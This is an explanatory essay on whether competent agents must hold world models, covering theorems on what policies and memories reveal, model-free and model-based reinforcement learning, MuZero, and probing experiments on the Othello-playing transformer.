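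The manufacturer could also compress the table. An optimal robot's answers about a given transition switch only once, so she could store the switching point instead of the separate answers. That takes 2,000 whole numbers from 0 to 50, or about 11,000 bits. Dividing each number by 50 gives an estimate of a transition probability. If an engineer now changes one number, all the robot's answers about that transition change consistently. The compressed table meets the structure claim, at least for these questions, although the robot still doesn't plan. Pressure to save space can turn a list of answers into a model, but compression here would save only about 11 kilobytes, which is negligible in a network with billions of weights.

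An agent with a single goal can manage with much less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, from the research group Dovetail, works out exactly how much its policy reveals. An observer starts out knowing nothing, so she considers every transition function equally likely. She then learns which policy is optimal for a known reward that depends on the state. There are |A|^|S| policies that choose an action from the current state alone. If we swap the effects of two actions in some state, an environment in which one policy is best becomes an environment in which another is best. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of environments, and ties have probability zero. Learning the policy cuts the possibilities to one part in |A|^|S|, which amounts to

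|S| log₂ |A| bits.

For 20 states and 5 actions this is about 46 bits. The transition function has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free real-valued parameters, so the policy leaves almost everything about the environment undetermined. The result holds for any reward that varies across states, but only for optimal policies without randomness or memory.

Writing the policy down as a table, with one of five actions for each of 20 states, also takes 46 bits. A count of information like this one can never rule out a table, and the paper makes no claim about the form the information takes inside the agent.

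### Bets that a memory has to support

Nayebi examines the agent's internal structure more directly by asking which past events its memory must distinguish. The agent sees only observations, which may not reveal the full state. A test consists of a series of actions and an event in the observations that follow, for example that the robot moves clockwise and its sensor then reads "lab". The agent bets for or against the event before the actions are taken, and it succeeds if it bet correctly. It may choose its bets at random.

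Let p be the probability of the event, and let the margin m be the distance between p and one half. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, its normalised regret is

δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

Suppose the event has a probability of 80 per cent, so that the margin m is 0.3, and the agent makes the worse bet a fifth of the time. It then succeeds in 68 per cent of cases instead of a possible 80 per cent, and its regret is 0.15. An agent with low regret must therefore seldom make the worse bet on events with a large margin. If an event is close to a coin toss, the worse bet succeeds almost as often as the better one, so we can infer little from low regret about how the agent bets.

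Suppose the robot is in the office and earlier received a signal about the door to the lab. A clockwise move reaches the lab with probability 0.9 after the signal "open" and 0.1 after "shut". The sensor reads "office" in both cases. If the robot's memory is the same after both signals, the probability b that it bets on reaching the lab must also be the same. Its regret is then 0.89 × (1 − b) after "open" and 0.89 × b after "shut". The average is 0.44 whatever b is, so a robot with lower average regret on this pair must remember the two signals differently.

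Nayebi's general bound has the same form. Let γ be the smallest margin that counts as confident, and let q be the proportion of cases in which the memory merges two histories that call for opposite confident bets. Then

average regret ≥ q × 2γ / (1 + 2γ).

In the example, γ is 0.4 and q is 1. If only one case in ten were like this, the bound would fall to 0.044.

This theorem is about an internal state, and it applies to agents that make mistakes, whereas Wentworth's repaired version of the good regulator theorem assumed optimal decisions. It also uses average regret, so the agent may fail completely at some tests. But Nayebi defines a memory as any function of the agent's history through which that history affects its choices, so a robot could satisfy the theorem by writing down 1 after one signal and 2 after the other. Like Wentworth's theorem, it establishes the correlation claim for the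 agent's memory but not the structure claim.

Two of Nayebi's corollaries sound more structural, but neither establishes the structure claim. The first concerns "informational modularity". If the tests fall into separate blocks, the memory must preserve the distinctions that each block needs, but the inequality behind this result would allow a single undivided memory to preserve them all. The second concerns two agents whose regret approaches zero and whose memories keep only the distinctions that confident bets require. Their memories must be the same up to a relabelling. A relabelling preserves which histories the agent stores as the same, but it can scramble every relation between the stored states, and the structure claim is about those relations.

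### What bets leave out

Even optimal bets may not reveal how likely an event is. In Nayebi's counterexample, the first observation is always the same, and one of two others then appears and repeats forever, like a lamp that turns either green or red and stays that way. Suppose green has probability 0.6 in one building and 0.9 in another. In both buildings, the best policy is to bet on an event if an unbroken run of green would satisfy it, and against it otherwise. An optimal robot therefore makes the same bets in either building, and it needs to remember only that green is more likely.

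An investigator can recover the probabilities by offering the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If she repeats the offer with K evenly spaced chances of winning, the mean squared error of her estimates is at most twice the agent's average regret plus 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries, the root mean squared error is at most 0.05 for an optimal agent and at most 0.15 for an agent with an average regret of 0.01. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, recover a model of the observations by resetting the agent so that they can question it repeatedly after the same history. Both methods obtain the model from behaviour, so neither shows how the agent stores it.

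The conclusions also depend on which tasks the evaluators choose. Nayebi states that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between states when none of its goals depend on the difference. If no bet concerns the door between the lobby and the store, the robot may forget every signal about it. A high score on programming tasks might therefore support conclusions about what a system must remember about code, but it would support none about what it stores about its overseers.

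### Agents that have to cope with change

Other theorems apply only to agents that perform well when the environment changes. Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem, for example, shows that an agent able to adapt to enough changes, such as someone tampering with a thermometer, must have learned an approximate model of what causes what.

The theorem doesn't rule out a lookup table. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent in this theorem already knows which change has occurred, and that the observer extracts the causal model by asking for the agent's policy under one change after another. A manufacturer could store a row for each change, including one that makes the robot ignore the thermometer if someone has tampered with it. Together, the rows would contain the causal information, but no part of the robot would need to represent the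 link between temperature and reading.

Recovering the transition function exactly still leaves some causal questions open. In Nayebi's example, a robot tries to open a door in one of two buildings, and the result depends on a hidden coin. In the first building, the door opens if the coin lands heads, whatever the robot does. In the second, it opens on heads if the robot pushes and on tails if it pulls. Pushing and pulling each work half the time in both buildings, so the transition function is the same. If the robot has pushed and the door has opened, pulling would also have worked in the first building but would have failed in the second. The robot can plan its next move without knowing which building it is in, but someone judging afterwards what it could have achieved by acting differently needs to know.

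Yamin and colleagues remove the assumption that the agent knows which change has occurred. Their agent has to work this out from experience and keep the result in memory. Suppose a robot starts work in one of two buildings without being told which, and the right way out of the office is clockwise in the first and anticlockwise in the second. Any robot that does nearly as well as possible in both buildings must reach the office with different memories in each, because otherwise it couldn't choose a different direction in each.

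They also calculate how different the memories must be. Suppose the robot always reaches the office at step five, rewards lose a tenth of their value at each step, and a wrong turn in the office loses the robot 10 points. If the robot's total is within one point of the best possible in both buildings, there must be some set of memory states whose probability differs by at least 0.66 between the buildings. If both buildings were equally likely, an engineer who knew how likely each memory state was in each building could then read the memory once and name the right building at least 83 per cent of the time.

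The result holds only if the robot needs to act differently in the two buildings. If one action is good enough in both, the robot's memory may not distinguish them, even though their doors work differently. Yamin and colleagues also state that having separate memories for the buildings doesn't mean the dynamics can be read from those memories. For example, the robot could store just the labels "first" and "second" and follow a fixed rule for each.

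For their second theorem, Yamin and colleagues assume that the memory is enough to predict the values of a set of probe goals, and they prove that someone can then decode from it how the agent's next action will change the state. One such goal might give one point if the next room is the lab and nothing otherwise. The value of moving clockwise under that goal is the probability that the move leads to the lab, so a memory that supplies these values also supplies the transition probabilities almost by definition. Because they assume that the memory supplies these values and do not derive this from good performance, the theorem adds little to the case for inferring a model from competence. The decodable information also covers only moves from the agent's present state, not the rest of the building.

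### The agent-like structure problem

None of these theorems proves that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, which is the conclusion many alignment researchers want. Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether the implication holds, and *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (johnswentworth, 2022) made the question better known. Wentworth's architecture includes a world model and a search process. The world model is a data structure that represents the world and exchanges information with the rest of the system only through a defined interface, and the search process sends queries to it. A proof that competent systems have this architecture would establish the planning claim and show engineers that the model and the search are separate parts.

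No one has proved that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. *Agent structure problem* calls this a "pre-formal conjecture". *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* describes a research project that was too short to turn the conjecture into a theorem and prove it, and asks under what conditions it might hold.

The word "probably" is essential because lookup tables are exceptions to the implication. A theorem would have to establish that such exceptions are rare among the systems that training or evolution produces. That requires a premise about how systems come to exist, as well as one about how well they perform. Researchers have several candidates for the premise about origins.

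One is limited size. A system can't contain a table with more entries than its memory can hold. *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?* tries to argue from this limit to a world model. It assumes that an action that works in one situation is likely to work in similar ones, so an agent can store worked examples and copy the action from the nearest one. In a varied enough environment, a limited memory can't hold an example close to every situation, so copying fails. The agent would then have to infer the state of the world from its observations and compute a response to it.

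The assumptions imply that copying fails, but the claim that a world model would replace it is a plausible guess. The post doesn't conclude that the agent would search, because the agent might compute the action from the state more as a calculator does. The map robot is an example. In a building with forty doors, its plan would fit into a memory far too small for a table, and it still wouldn't compare routes. So limited memory can rule out a table even if the agent doesn't plan.

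A second candidate is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple solutions among those that fit the data. A program that contains the transition function and a planning algorithm can work out an answer to any of the composite goals. A lookup table gets longer as goals are added but this program doesn't, so the program is shorter once there are enough goals. This follows from counting, but it remains a conjecture that no still shorter program does well without a model, and that training favours short programs in the relevant sense. A network that can do only a fixed amount of computation before it answers might be able to store many rules more easily than it can run a long search. And if there are few goals, simplicity bias can favour a solution without a model, as it does for the greenhouse controller that always runs its pump.

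The third candidate is generalisation to goals outside the agent's training. The recovery theorem considers only performance, so it does not distinguish a robot whose manufacturer filled in every answer from one that worked the answers out. Testing them on new goals can. A table with rows only for the training questions, and random answers to everything else, would get 100 new yes-or-no questions right with a probability of about one in 10^30. Success on that scale rules out pure memorisation beyond reasonable doubt, provided the new questions are absent from training.

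It still leaves open what the agent learned instead. A robot trained to bet on "more than 5 openings" and "at most 8 openings" can answer a question about 3 or 12 by copying its nearest training example. Evaluators would learn more by testing a different kind of goal. Suppose a robot trained only on questions about individual doors had to deliver parcels and chose the most reliable route through several doors on its first attempt. The easiest explanation would be that it had stored what it learned about each door in a form it could combine in new ways. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with low regret on their small set of goals has enough information, in principle, to pursue any goal. The answer table also contains that information, but it has no entry that gives a route for a delivery.

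## Model-free and model-based reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has its own terms for the difference between storing answers and storing the facts needed to work them out. A *model-based* agent learns what its actions lead to and uses those predictions to choose. A *model-free* agent learns how much reward each action tends to bring, without predicting what the action will do. Classifying the algorithm that produced a system as model-based or model-free often gives the wrong answer about whether the system itself has a world model.

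### Two ways to value an action

Both kinds of agent can choose by comparing action values. The value Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Q-learning*, a standard model-free algorithm, corrects one value after each move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

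Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, the maximum is over its next actions a′, and α is a learning rate. Suppose a delivery robot in the office values a clockwise move at 6. It makes the move, receives no reward on the way and arrives in the lab, where its best action is worth 10. With α = 0.5 and γ = 1, the value of the move rises to 8. The robot can then discard the experience, because it never needs to record that the office leads to the lab.

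A model-based agent learns an approximate transition function P̂ and a reward function R̂, and can calculate the same value by looking one step ahead:

Q(s, a) = Σ P̂_ss′(a) [R̂(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summed over s′,

where V(s′) is the value of the best action in s′. If the door opens on 90 per cent of tries, the lab is worth 10 and staying in the office is worth 6, a clockwise move is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6, or 9.6. If the robot learns that the door now opens only half the time, it changes one probability and the result drops to 8. A Q-learning robot would have to try the door repeatedly. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* gives this as a general weakness of model-free methods: they need many interactions, and have to relearn their policy when the dynamics change.

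### What the label describes

"Model-free" could describe how engineers trained an agent, what the agent stores, or what it computes when it acts. Which meaning we use makes no difference for the two robots above, but it does for Dyna, a design that Richard Sutton introduced in 1990. A Dyna agent learns a transition function and uses it between moves to generate imaginary experience, from which it learns action values. It therefore stores a model and learns with it, but it can choose an action by looking up those values, without any lookahead.

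*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) separates methods that use a model to improve acting from methods that use it to improve learning. The Dreamer agents, for instance, compute their policies entirely from data that a learned model generates. The claim by Richens and colleagues that there is "no model-free path" to general agents concerns only the information in a policy.

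### Storing where each state leads

In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed a method that fits neither label well. The *successor representation* records how much time an agent can expect to spend in each state after starting from a given one. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* defines it as

M(s, s′) = E[Σ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s], summed over t,

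where 1(sₜ = s′) is 1 if the agent is in s′ at time t and 0 otherwise. If R(s′) is the reward in s′, the value of a state is

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′), summed over s′.

The agent can learn M by the same kind of correction as in Q-learning, using visits to states instead of rewards. The training is therefore model-free, although the agent stores predictions about states.

In a simple example, state 1 leads to 3 and then to 5, where the reward is 10, while state 2 leads to 4 and then to 6, where the reward is 1. With γ = 1, the row of M for state 1 has a 1 for states 1, 3 and 5 and a 0 for the rest, so state 1 is worth 10. State 2 is worth 1. A learner that can choose where to start should therefore choose state 1.

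Now the rewards swap. The learner discovers this by starting several times from states 3 and 4, but never from 1 or 2. It updates R to 1 for state 5 and 10 for state 6. The rows of M are still correct, so the formula immediately gives 1 for state 1 and 10 for state 2.

Suppose instead that the rewards stay the same and the links swap, so that state 3 leads to state 6 and state 4 leads to state 5. The learner again starts only from states 3 and 4. It corrects the rows of M for those two states, but the row for state 1 still contains a visit to state 5. The learner therefore still values state 1 at 10 and state 2 at 1, although the correct values are now 1 for state 1 and 10 for state 2.

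| Learner | What it stores | Choice after the rewards swap | Choice after the links swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Action values | State 1 (wrong) | State 1 (wrong) |
| Successor representation | Expected visits, rewards | State 2 (right) | State 1 (wrong) |
| Lookahead with a transition function | Single links, rewards | State 2 (right) | State 2 (right) |

The successor representation meets the structure claim for long-run relations, such as state 1 eventually leading to state 5. After the links swap, an engineer can make the agent value state 1 correctly by moving the expected visit in state 1's row from 5 to 6. The representation does not meet the claim for single links, because no entry stands for the link from 3 to 5 alone. To change that link, the engineer has to rewrite the row for every state from which the agent would pass through 3.

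M also depends on the agent's policy. Suppose state 3 has a second exit to a state 7, which is worth nothing, so the agent never takes it. If the reward at 7 later rises to 20, the value of state 1 does not change, because M(1, 7) is zero. An agent with a transition function would find the route to 7 by looking ahead.

### A test on people

In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues ran the two-chain experiment on people. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the design. Participants first learn two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward. They then see sequences that begin at the second picture, with either the rewards or the last pictures swapped. Finally, they say which of the two original starting pictures they prefer.

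Momennejad and colleagues found that people revised their preferences more reliably when the rewards had swapped than when the links had. Pure Q-learning predicts no revision in either case, and a fully informed lookahead predicts equally reliable revision in both. The difference suggests that people rely partly on something like a successor representation. But they sometimes adjusted to the swapped links, so a successor representation alone does not explain their choices.

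A model-based learner can show the same difference if it learns links more slowly than rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a learner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. On the two chains, this learner would adjust to swapped rewards after one new experience from each middle state, since its estimates would become 1.9 for state 5 and 9.1 for state 6. After one experience of the swapped links, it would still give the old link from state 3 a probability of 0.7, so it would value state 1 at 7.3 and state 2 at 3.7, and wrongly choose state 1. After a second experience, the values would be 5.4 and 5.6, and it would choose correctly. More practice from states 3 and 4 should therefore help a slow model-based learner, but a pure successor representation would still be wrong about state 1.

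### The two-step task

The best-known experiment for telling the two kinds of learning apart uses random transitions instead of a single swap. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) gave 17 people about 200 trials each. On every trial the participant chose between two symbols, A and B. A led to second-stage state a 70 per cent of the time and to state b otherwise, and B did the reverse. In either state the participant then chose between two options, each with its own slowly changing chance of paying money.

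Trials on which a rare transition leads to a reward are the most informative. Suppose a learner with a learning rate of 0.5 values everything at 0.5. It chooses A, unexpectedly arrives in state b and wins. A simple model-free learner raises the value of A to 0.75 and is more likely to choose A again. A model-based learner raises the value of b to 0.75. It then values A at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75, or 0.575, and B at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75, or 0.675, so it tends to switch to B. The sign of model-based choice is therefore that people repeat a rewarded first choice after a common transition but switch after a rare one.

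Daw and colleagues found signs of both strategies. Rewards generally led people to repeat their first choice, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. They fitted a mixture of the two algorithms to each person's choices, and the median weights were 61 per cent model-free and 39 per cent model-based. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) still uses simplified versions of these algorithms as its baselines.

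Researchers have also given the task to language models. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) concluded from the signature that GPT-3, an early large language model, used a deliberate model-based approach. *CogBench* (2024) turned the signature into a score for "model-basedness". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which assesses a language model fine-tuned to predict human choices, claims that solving the task requires an internal representation of its transition structure.

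That claim is too strong. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated the original task in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* and found that a model-based agent won on 55.7 per cent of trials and a simple model-free agent on 55.8 per cent. Neither did significantly better than an agent that made its first choice at random and learned only at the second stage. Outcomes in the task depend so much on chance that knowing the transitions hardly improves an agent's results.

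### Habits that look like plans

Akam and colleagues then simulated a version of the task in which planning brings more reward. The common transition has a probability of 0.8, and there is no second choice. One of the two states gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. The model-based agent was rewarded on 64.9 per cent of trials and the simple model-free agent on 59.4 per cent.

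In this version, even the simple model-free agent showed the model-based signature, although its updates ignored the transitions. The more strongly the agent already prefers the better symbol, the more likely it is to choose it, and that symbol more often leads to a common transition followed by a reward. Trials with a common transition and a reward therefore tend to begin with a strong preference, which carries over to the next choice. Akam and colleagues confirmed that statistically correcting for the tendency to repeat correct choices removes this effect.

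The correction does not help against the "reward-as-cue" agent, which has a richer representation of its situation. This agent learns separate values for A and B in each of four situations, defined by where the last trial ended and whether it was rewarded. Model-free learning leads it to a fixed habit: it chooses A after a reward in a or no reward in b, and B after a reward in b or no reward in a. If it picks A, lands in b and is rewarded, it switches to B, just as a planner would. But it stores no probability of getting from A to b and never looks ahead.

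While state a is the better one, the last trial leads the habit to choose A 80 per cent of the time. Choosing A wins with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and choosing B wins with probability 0.32. If we ignore the moments when the states swap roles, the habit wins on about 61 per cent of trials, more often than the simple model-free agent does. A careful analyst can still identify the habit, because only the most recent trial affects its choice.

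A "latent-state" agent is harder to detect. It estimates the probability that a is currently the better state, updates this estimate after every trial, and has a fixed preference for A when a seems better and for B when b does. It won about as often as the model-based agent, and its choices depended on past trials in much the same way. Akam and colleagues could distinguish the two by fitting both algorithms to simulated sessions of 10,000 trials, but they warn that this will be harder with real data. They describe the estimate as a form of world model, but it covers only the present state, and the agent has no model of what its actions lead to.

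Akam and colleagues suggest occasionally reversing the transitions, so that A leads mostly to b. The fixed habit would then choose correctly only 20 per cent of the time and win on about 39 per cent of trials, which is worse than choosing at random. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a task with such reversals. Reversals make imitation harder but not impossible. With two possible arrangements of rewards and two of transitions, an agent that could recognise all four combinations would need only a four-line table to choose well.

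### A network that learns its own way of learning

Training can also produce the signature in a neural network. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes a recurrent network that learned a variant of the two-step task through model-free training. A recurrent network's activations carry information from one step to the next. In each episode, one second-stage state, chosen at random, gave a reward 90 per cent of the time, and the other did so 10 per cent of the time. The transition probabilities were always 75 and 25 per cent.

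The trained network switched after a rewarded rare transition and stayed after a rewarded common one, a pattern the paper calls "perfectly model-based". When the researchers withheld the rewards from its input, its performance fell to chance. The result shows that a network can adapt to rewards by a procedure quite different from the algorithm that trained its weights, but not that the procedure uses a transition model. Because only the rewards varied between episodes, the network could have learned the reward-as-cue habit or something like the latent-state strategy. The paper acknowledges this and cites Akam and colleagues for the alternative interpretations.

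### Stored experience as a model

Many model-free agents keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions that they reuse for learning. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) defines a model as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a next state. A replay buffer does this for any state-action pair it contains. The paper also defines planning broadly, as using extra computation but no new data to improve predictions or behaviour. By this definition, an agent can plan by replaying stored transitions.

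On the two chains, a Q-learning agent could keep the latest transition from each state in a buffer. After the links swap, the buffer contains the old transition from 1 to 3 and the new one from 3 to 6. Replaying both repeatedly lowers the value of 3 and then of 1, so the agent eventually chooses state 2 without returning to state 1. The same procedure works after the rewards swap. If the agent also kept its outdated transitions, it would learn a blend of the old and new values.

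Such a buffer meets the structure claim for the transitions it contains. If an engineer edits the stored transition from state 3 to state 5 so that it leads to state 6 instead, the agent's preference between states 1 and 2 changes, but only after some replay. If the agent had to choose immediately after the edit, it would look up the old values and choose state 1. The agent therefore doesn't meet the planning claim at the moment of choice, even though van Hasselt and colleagues would count the replay as planning.

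A buffer also contains only transitions the agent has made. A learned model can generalise to unfamiliar states and to actions the agent did not take, so the agent can search forward from wherever it is. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that, in a four-room maze, agents that searched more deeply with a learned model needed fewer steps.

This flexibility isn't necessary for learning efficiently. van Hasselt and colleagues compared two agents on 26 Atari video games: SimPLe, which learned its policy entirely from experience generated by a neural network, and a tuned version of Rainbow DQN, a model-free agent with a replay buffer. Rainbow matched SimPLe's final median score after 70,000 interactions, about two thirds as many as SimPLe had used. By 100,000 interactions, Rainbow's median was roughly 25 per cent higher, and it scored higher on 17 of the games. It also learned from only 3.2 million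 replayed transitions, while SimPLe learned from 15.2 million generated ones. Learning from little data is therefore poor evidence that an agent has a model which generalises beyond its experience.

### MuZero's model

MuZero, a program from DeepMind, is a clear example of a model-based agent by design. It learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without receiving their rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) specifies three learned functions:

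s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ),
(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ),
(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

The function h turns the observations so far into an internal state. The function g takes an internal state and an imagined action, and returns a predicted reward and the next internal state. The function f predicts a policy p and a value v from any internal state. MuZero uses these functions to search through sequences of actions before it moves.

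During training, MuZero feeds the actions from a stretch of real play to g one at a time and compares the predictions at each step with three targets: the reward it received, the share of its search devoted to each action, and an estimate of the value based on later rewards and searches. No target requires the internal states to match real positions or g to predict the next observation.

Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offers a theory of why such a model might be enough. One step of calculating the value of a policy π, known as a Bellman update, is

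(T_π v)(s) = Σ π(a|s) [R(s, a) + γ Σ P_ss′(a) v(s′)],

where the outer sum is over actions, the inner one is over next states, and v gives each state a provisional value. A model is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions v, if it always produces the same update as the environment does. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that such a model can disregard aspects of the environment that don't bear on the task.

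A value-equivalent model can even get the links wrong. Suppose that states 5 and 6 in the two chains both give a reward of 10, and that every function v in the chosen set gives them equal values. A model in which 3 leads to 6 and 4 leads to 5 has both links backwards but is still value equivalent. If the reward at 6 then falls to 1, an agent that looks ahead with this model will value state 1 at 1 instead of its true value of 10, and so choose state 2. An agent with an accurate successor representation would correctly choose state 1. Lookahead therefore guarantees a good response to new rewards only if the model preserves the distinctions that the new rewards make important.

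### What MuZero's model gets right

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MuZero as learning a value-equivalent model. He et al. tested whether it does. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards the models predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those sequences actually produced.

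The predictions were highly accurate for one or two steps, but the errors grew with the number of steps, even for actions chosen by the agent's own policy. The models were also less accurate for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training made large errors about the better policies that the same agents learned later. If a model underestimates the value of a better policy, the agent can't discover that policy by searching the model.

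He and colleagues also examined how much the agents could gain by searching. MuZero chooses which imagined action to explore next by maximising

Q(z, a) + c × p(a|z) × √N / (1 + N(a)),

where z is the internal state, Q is the action's estimated value, p is its probability under the learned policy, N is the number of simulations so far from that state, N(a) is how many of them tried the action, and c is about 1.25. After 100 simulations, an untried action receives a bonus of about 11.3 if the policy gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 0.13 if the probability is 0.01. The search therefore stays close to what the agent would do anyway.

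When He and colleagues removed this guidance and the value estimates at the end of each simulation, search with the learned model partly worked in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the guidance restored, search improved on the policy's choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though much less than search with a perfect model did. In Breakout it never outperformed the policy. They conclude that the guidance keeps the search in regions where the model is accurate, and suggest the model may help mainly by giving the agent a better way to represent values and policies.

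MuZero does search, despite these results. The search is in its code, and complete agents, with their value estimates, played much better with it than without it. But the planning claim also requires a model whose relations mirror the environment, and MuZero's model does this only roughly, and mainly for familiar actions. He et al. caution that their findings may not apply to agents with additional training targets. One such agent is EfficientZero, which also learns to make each predicted internal state match the one it computes from the next real observation (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

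### Changing the rewards or the dynamics

Knowing how engineers trained an agent does not settle any of the three claims. Letcher and colleagues recovered an environment's dynamics from the values of model-free agents, so the correlation claim can be true without model-based training. A model-free agent's replay buffer can contain links that an engineer can edit, while a model trained for value equivalence can have such links backwards. A Dyna agent has a model but can choose actions by looking them up, whereas some networks trained without a model on the puzzle game Sokoban appear to plan.

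Researchers learn more by changing the rewards or the dynamics and observing what the agent then chooses. They should let the agent discover the change somewhere other than the point of choice, as in the experiment with the two chains, because otherwise it can learn new values there. They should also test the agent immediately and after a delay. A correct choice made immediately is better evidence of lookahead than one that appears only after the delay, when the agent may have worked out new values by replay.

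The changes an agent met in training also matter. The recurrent network in *Learning to reinforcement learn* had practised on many episodes with different rewards but the same transition probabilities, so its skill at adapting to new rewards could be a habit. If researchers reversed the transition probabilities and the network kept choosing the wrong symbol, it might have no transition model, or it might have one that it could not update because the probabilities had never changed before. Its choices would be the same in both cases, so researchers would have to look for the transition probabilities inside the network, reverse them there, and see whether its choices changed to match.

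## Evidence that trained networks hold structured models

A successful probe supports the correlation claim but is weak evidence that the network holds a structured model. The rest of the network may not use the information the probe reads, or the probe may have computed the answer itself.

### What the probe contributes

Activations often preserve everything about the input. A list of moves in a board game determines the position, so a powerful enough probe could compute the position from any activations that preserve the list. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that an expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from such activations.

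"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" proposes a control task to measure how much a probe contributes to its own accuracy. In the main example, a probe uses the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a text with its part of speech. The control task assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3 per cent on parts of speech and 92.8 per cent on random labels, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 per cent, a selectivity of 26 points. The two probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the linear probe's accuracy is stronger evidence about what ELMo encodes.

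The control task doesn't completely isolate the probe's own contribution, because its labels depend on the identity of each word, which the activations may also encode. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74 per cent on random labels, which made it the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the network really encodes a property. But a probe could also be highly selective on the unused floor plan, so researchers have to change the encoded information to find out whether the network uses it.

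### A network trained on Othello moves

The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to continue lists of moves. The network, Othello-GPT, never received a board or the rules.

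After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because when the researchers removed every game that began with C5 from the training data, the error rate on games the network had never seen was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe, a small neural network, got about 1.7 per cent of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26 per cent wrong when applied to an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, so its accuracy depended on how the trained network encoded the moves.

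The researchers took an unfinished game and chose one disc to change, for example from white to black on E6. They adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output matched the new board, then let the network finish its computation. Changing one disc can affect which moves are legal elsewhere, so they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the new board, counting both wrong and missing moves. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had stayed the same. On boards that no legal game can produce, it averaged 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The researchers had not trained the probe on legal moves, so the method did not guarantee this match.

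When one disc changes, Othello-GPT's predictions change for the squares in line with it, as the rules require. This is good evidence that the network holds a structured model of the current position. It isn't evidence of planning, because Othello-GPT predicts legal moves rather than winning ones.

Li and colleagues thought the network represented the board nonlinearly, because linear probes were wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that those probes had been trained to predict the wrong variable. The activations record whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right about up to 99.6 per cent of squares, compared with 75 per cent for "black", "white" and "empty". A disc is black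 if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's, and a linear probe can't compute this either-or condition from whose turn it is and whose disc it is. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the information.

The new variable also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding a fixed direction to the activations, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned very similar board features. This shows that the board representation isn't unique to one network, but the evidence that a network uses it comes from the editing experiments.

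### One board and many local rules

Researchers who reverse-engineered Othello-GPT in 2024 found many separate rules for flipping discs, each tied to particular squares, whereas a programmer would write a single rule and apply it to the whole board. For example, one neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if a player has just moved to A4 and discs already occupy B4 and C4. This rule is wrong in some positions, and later layers then correct the result.

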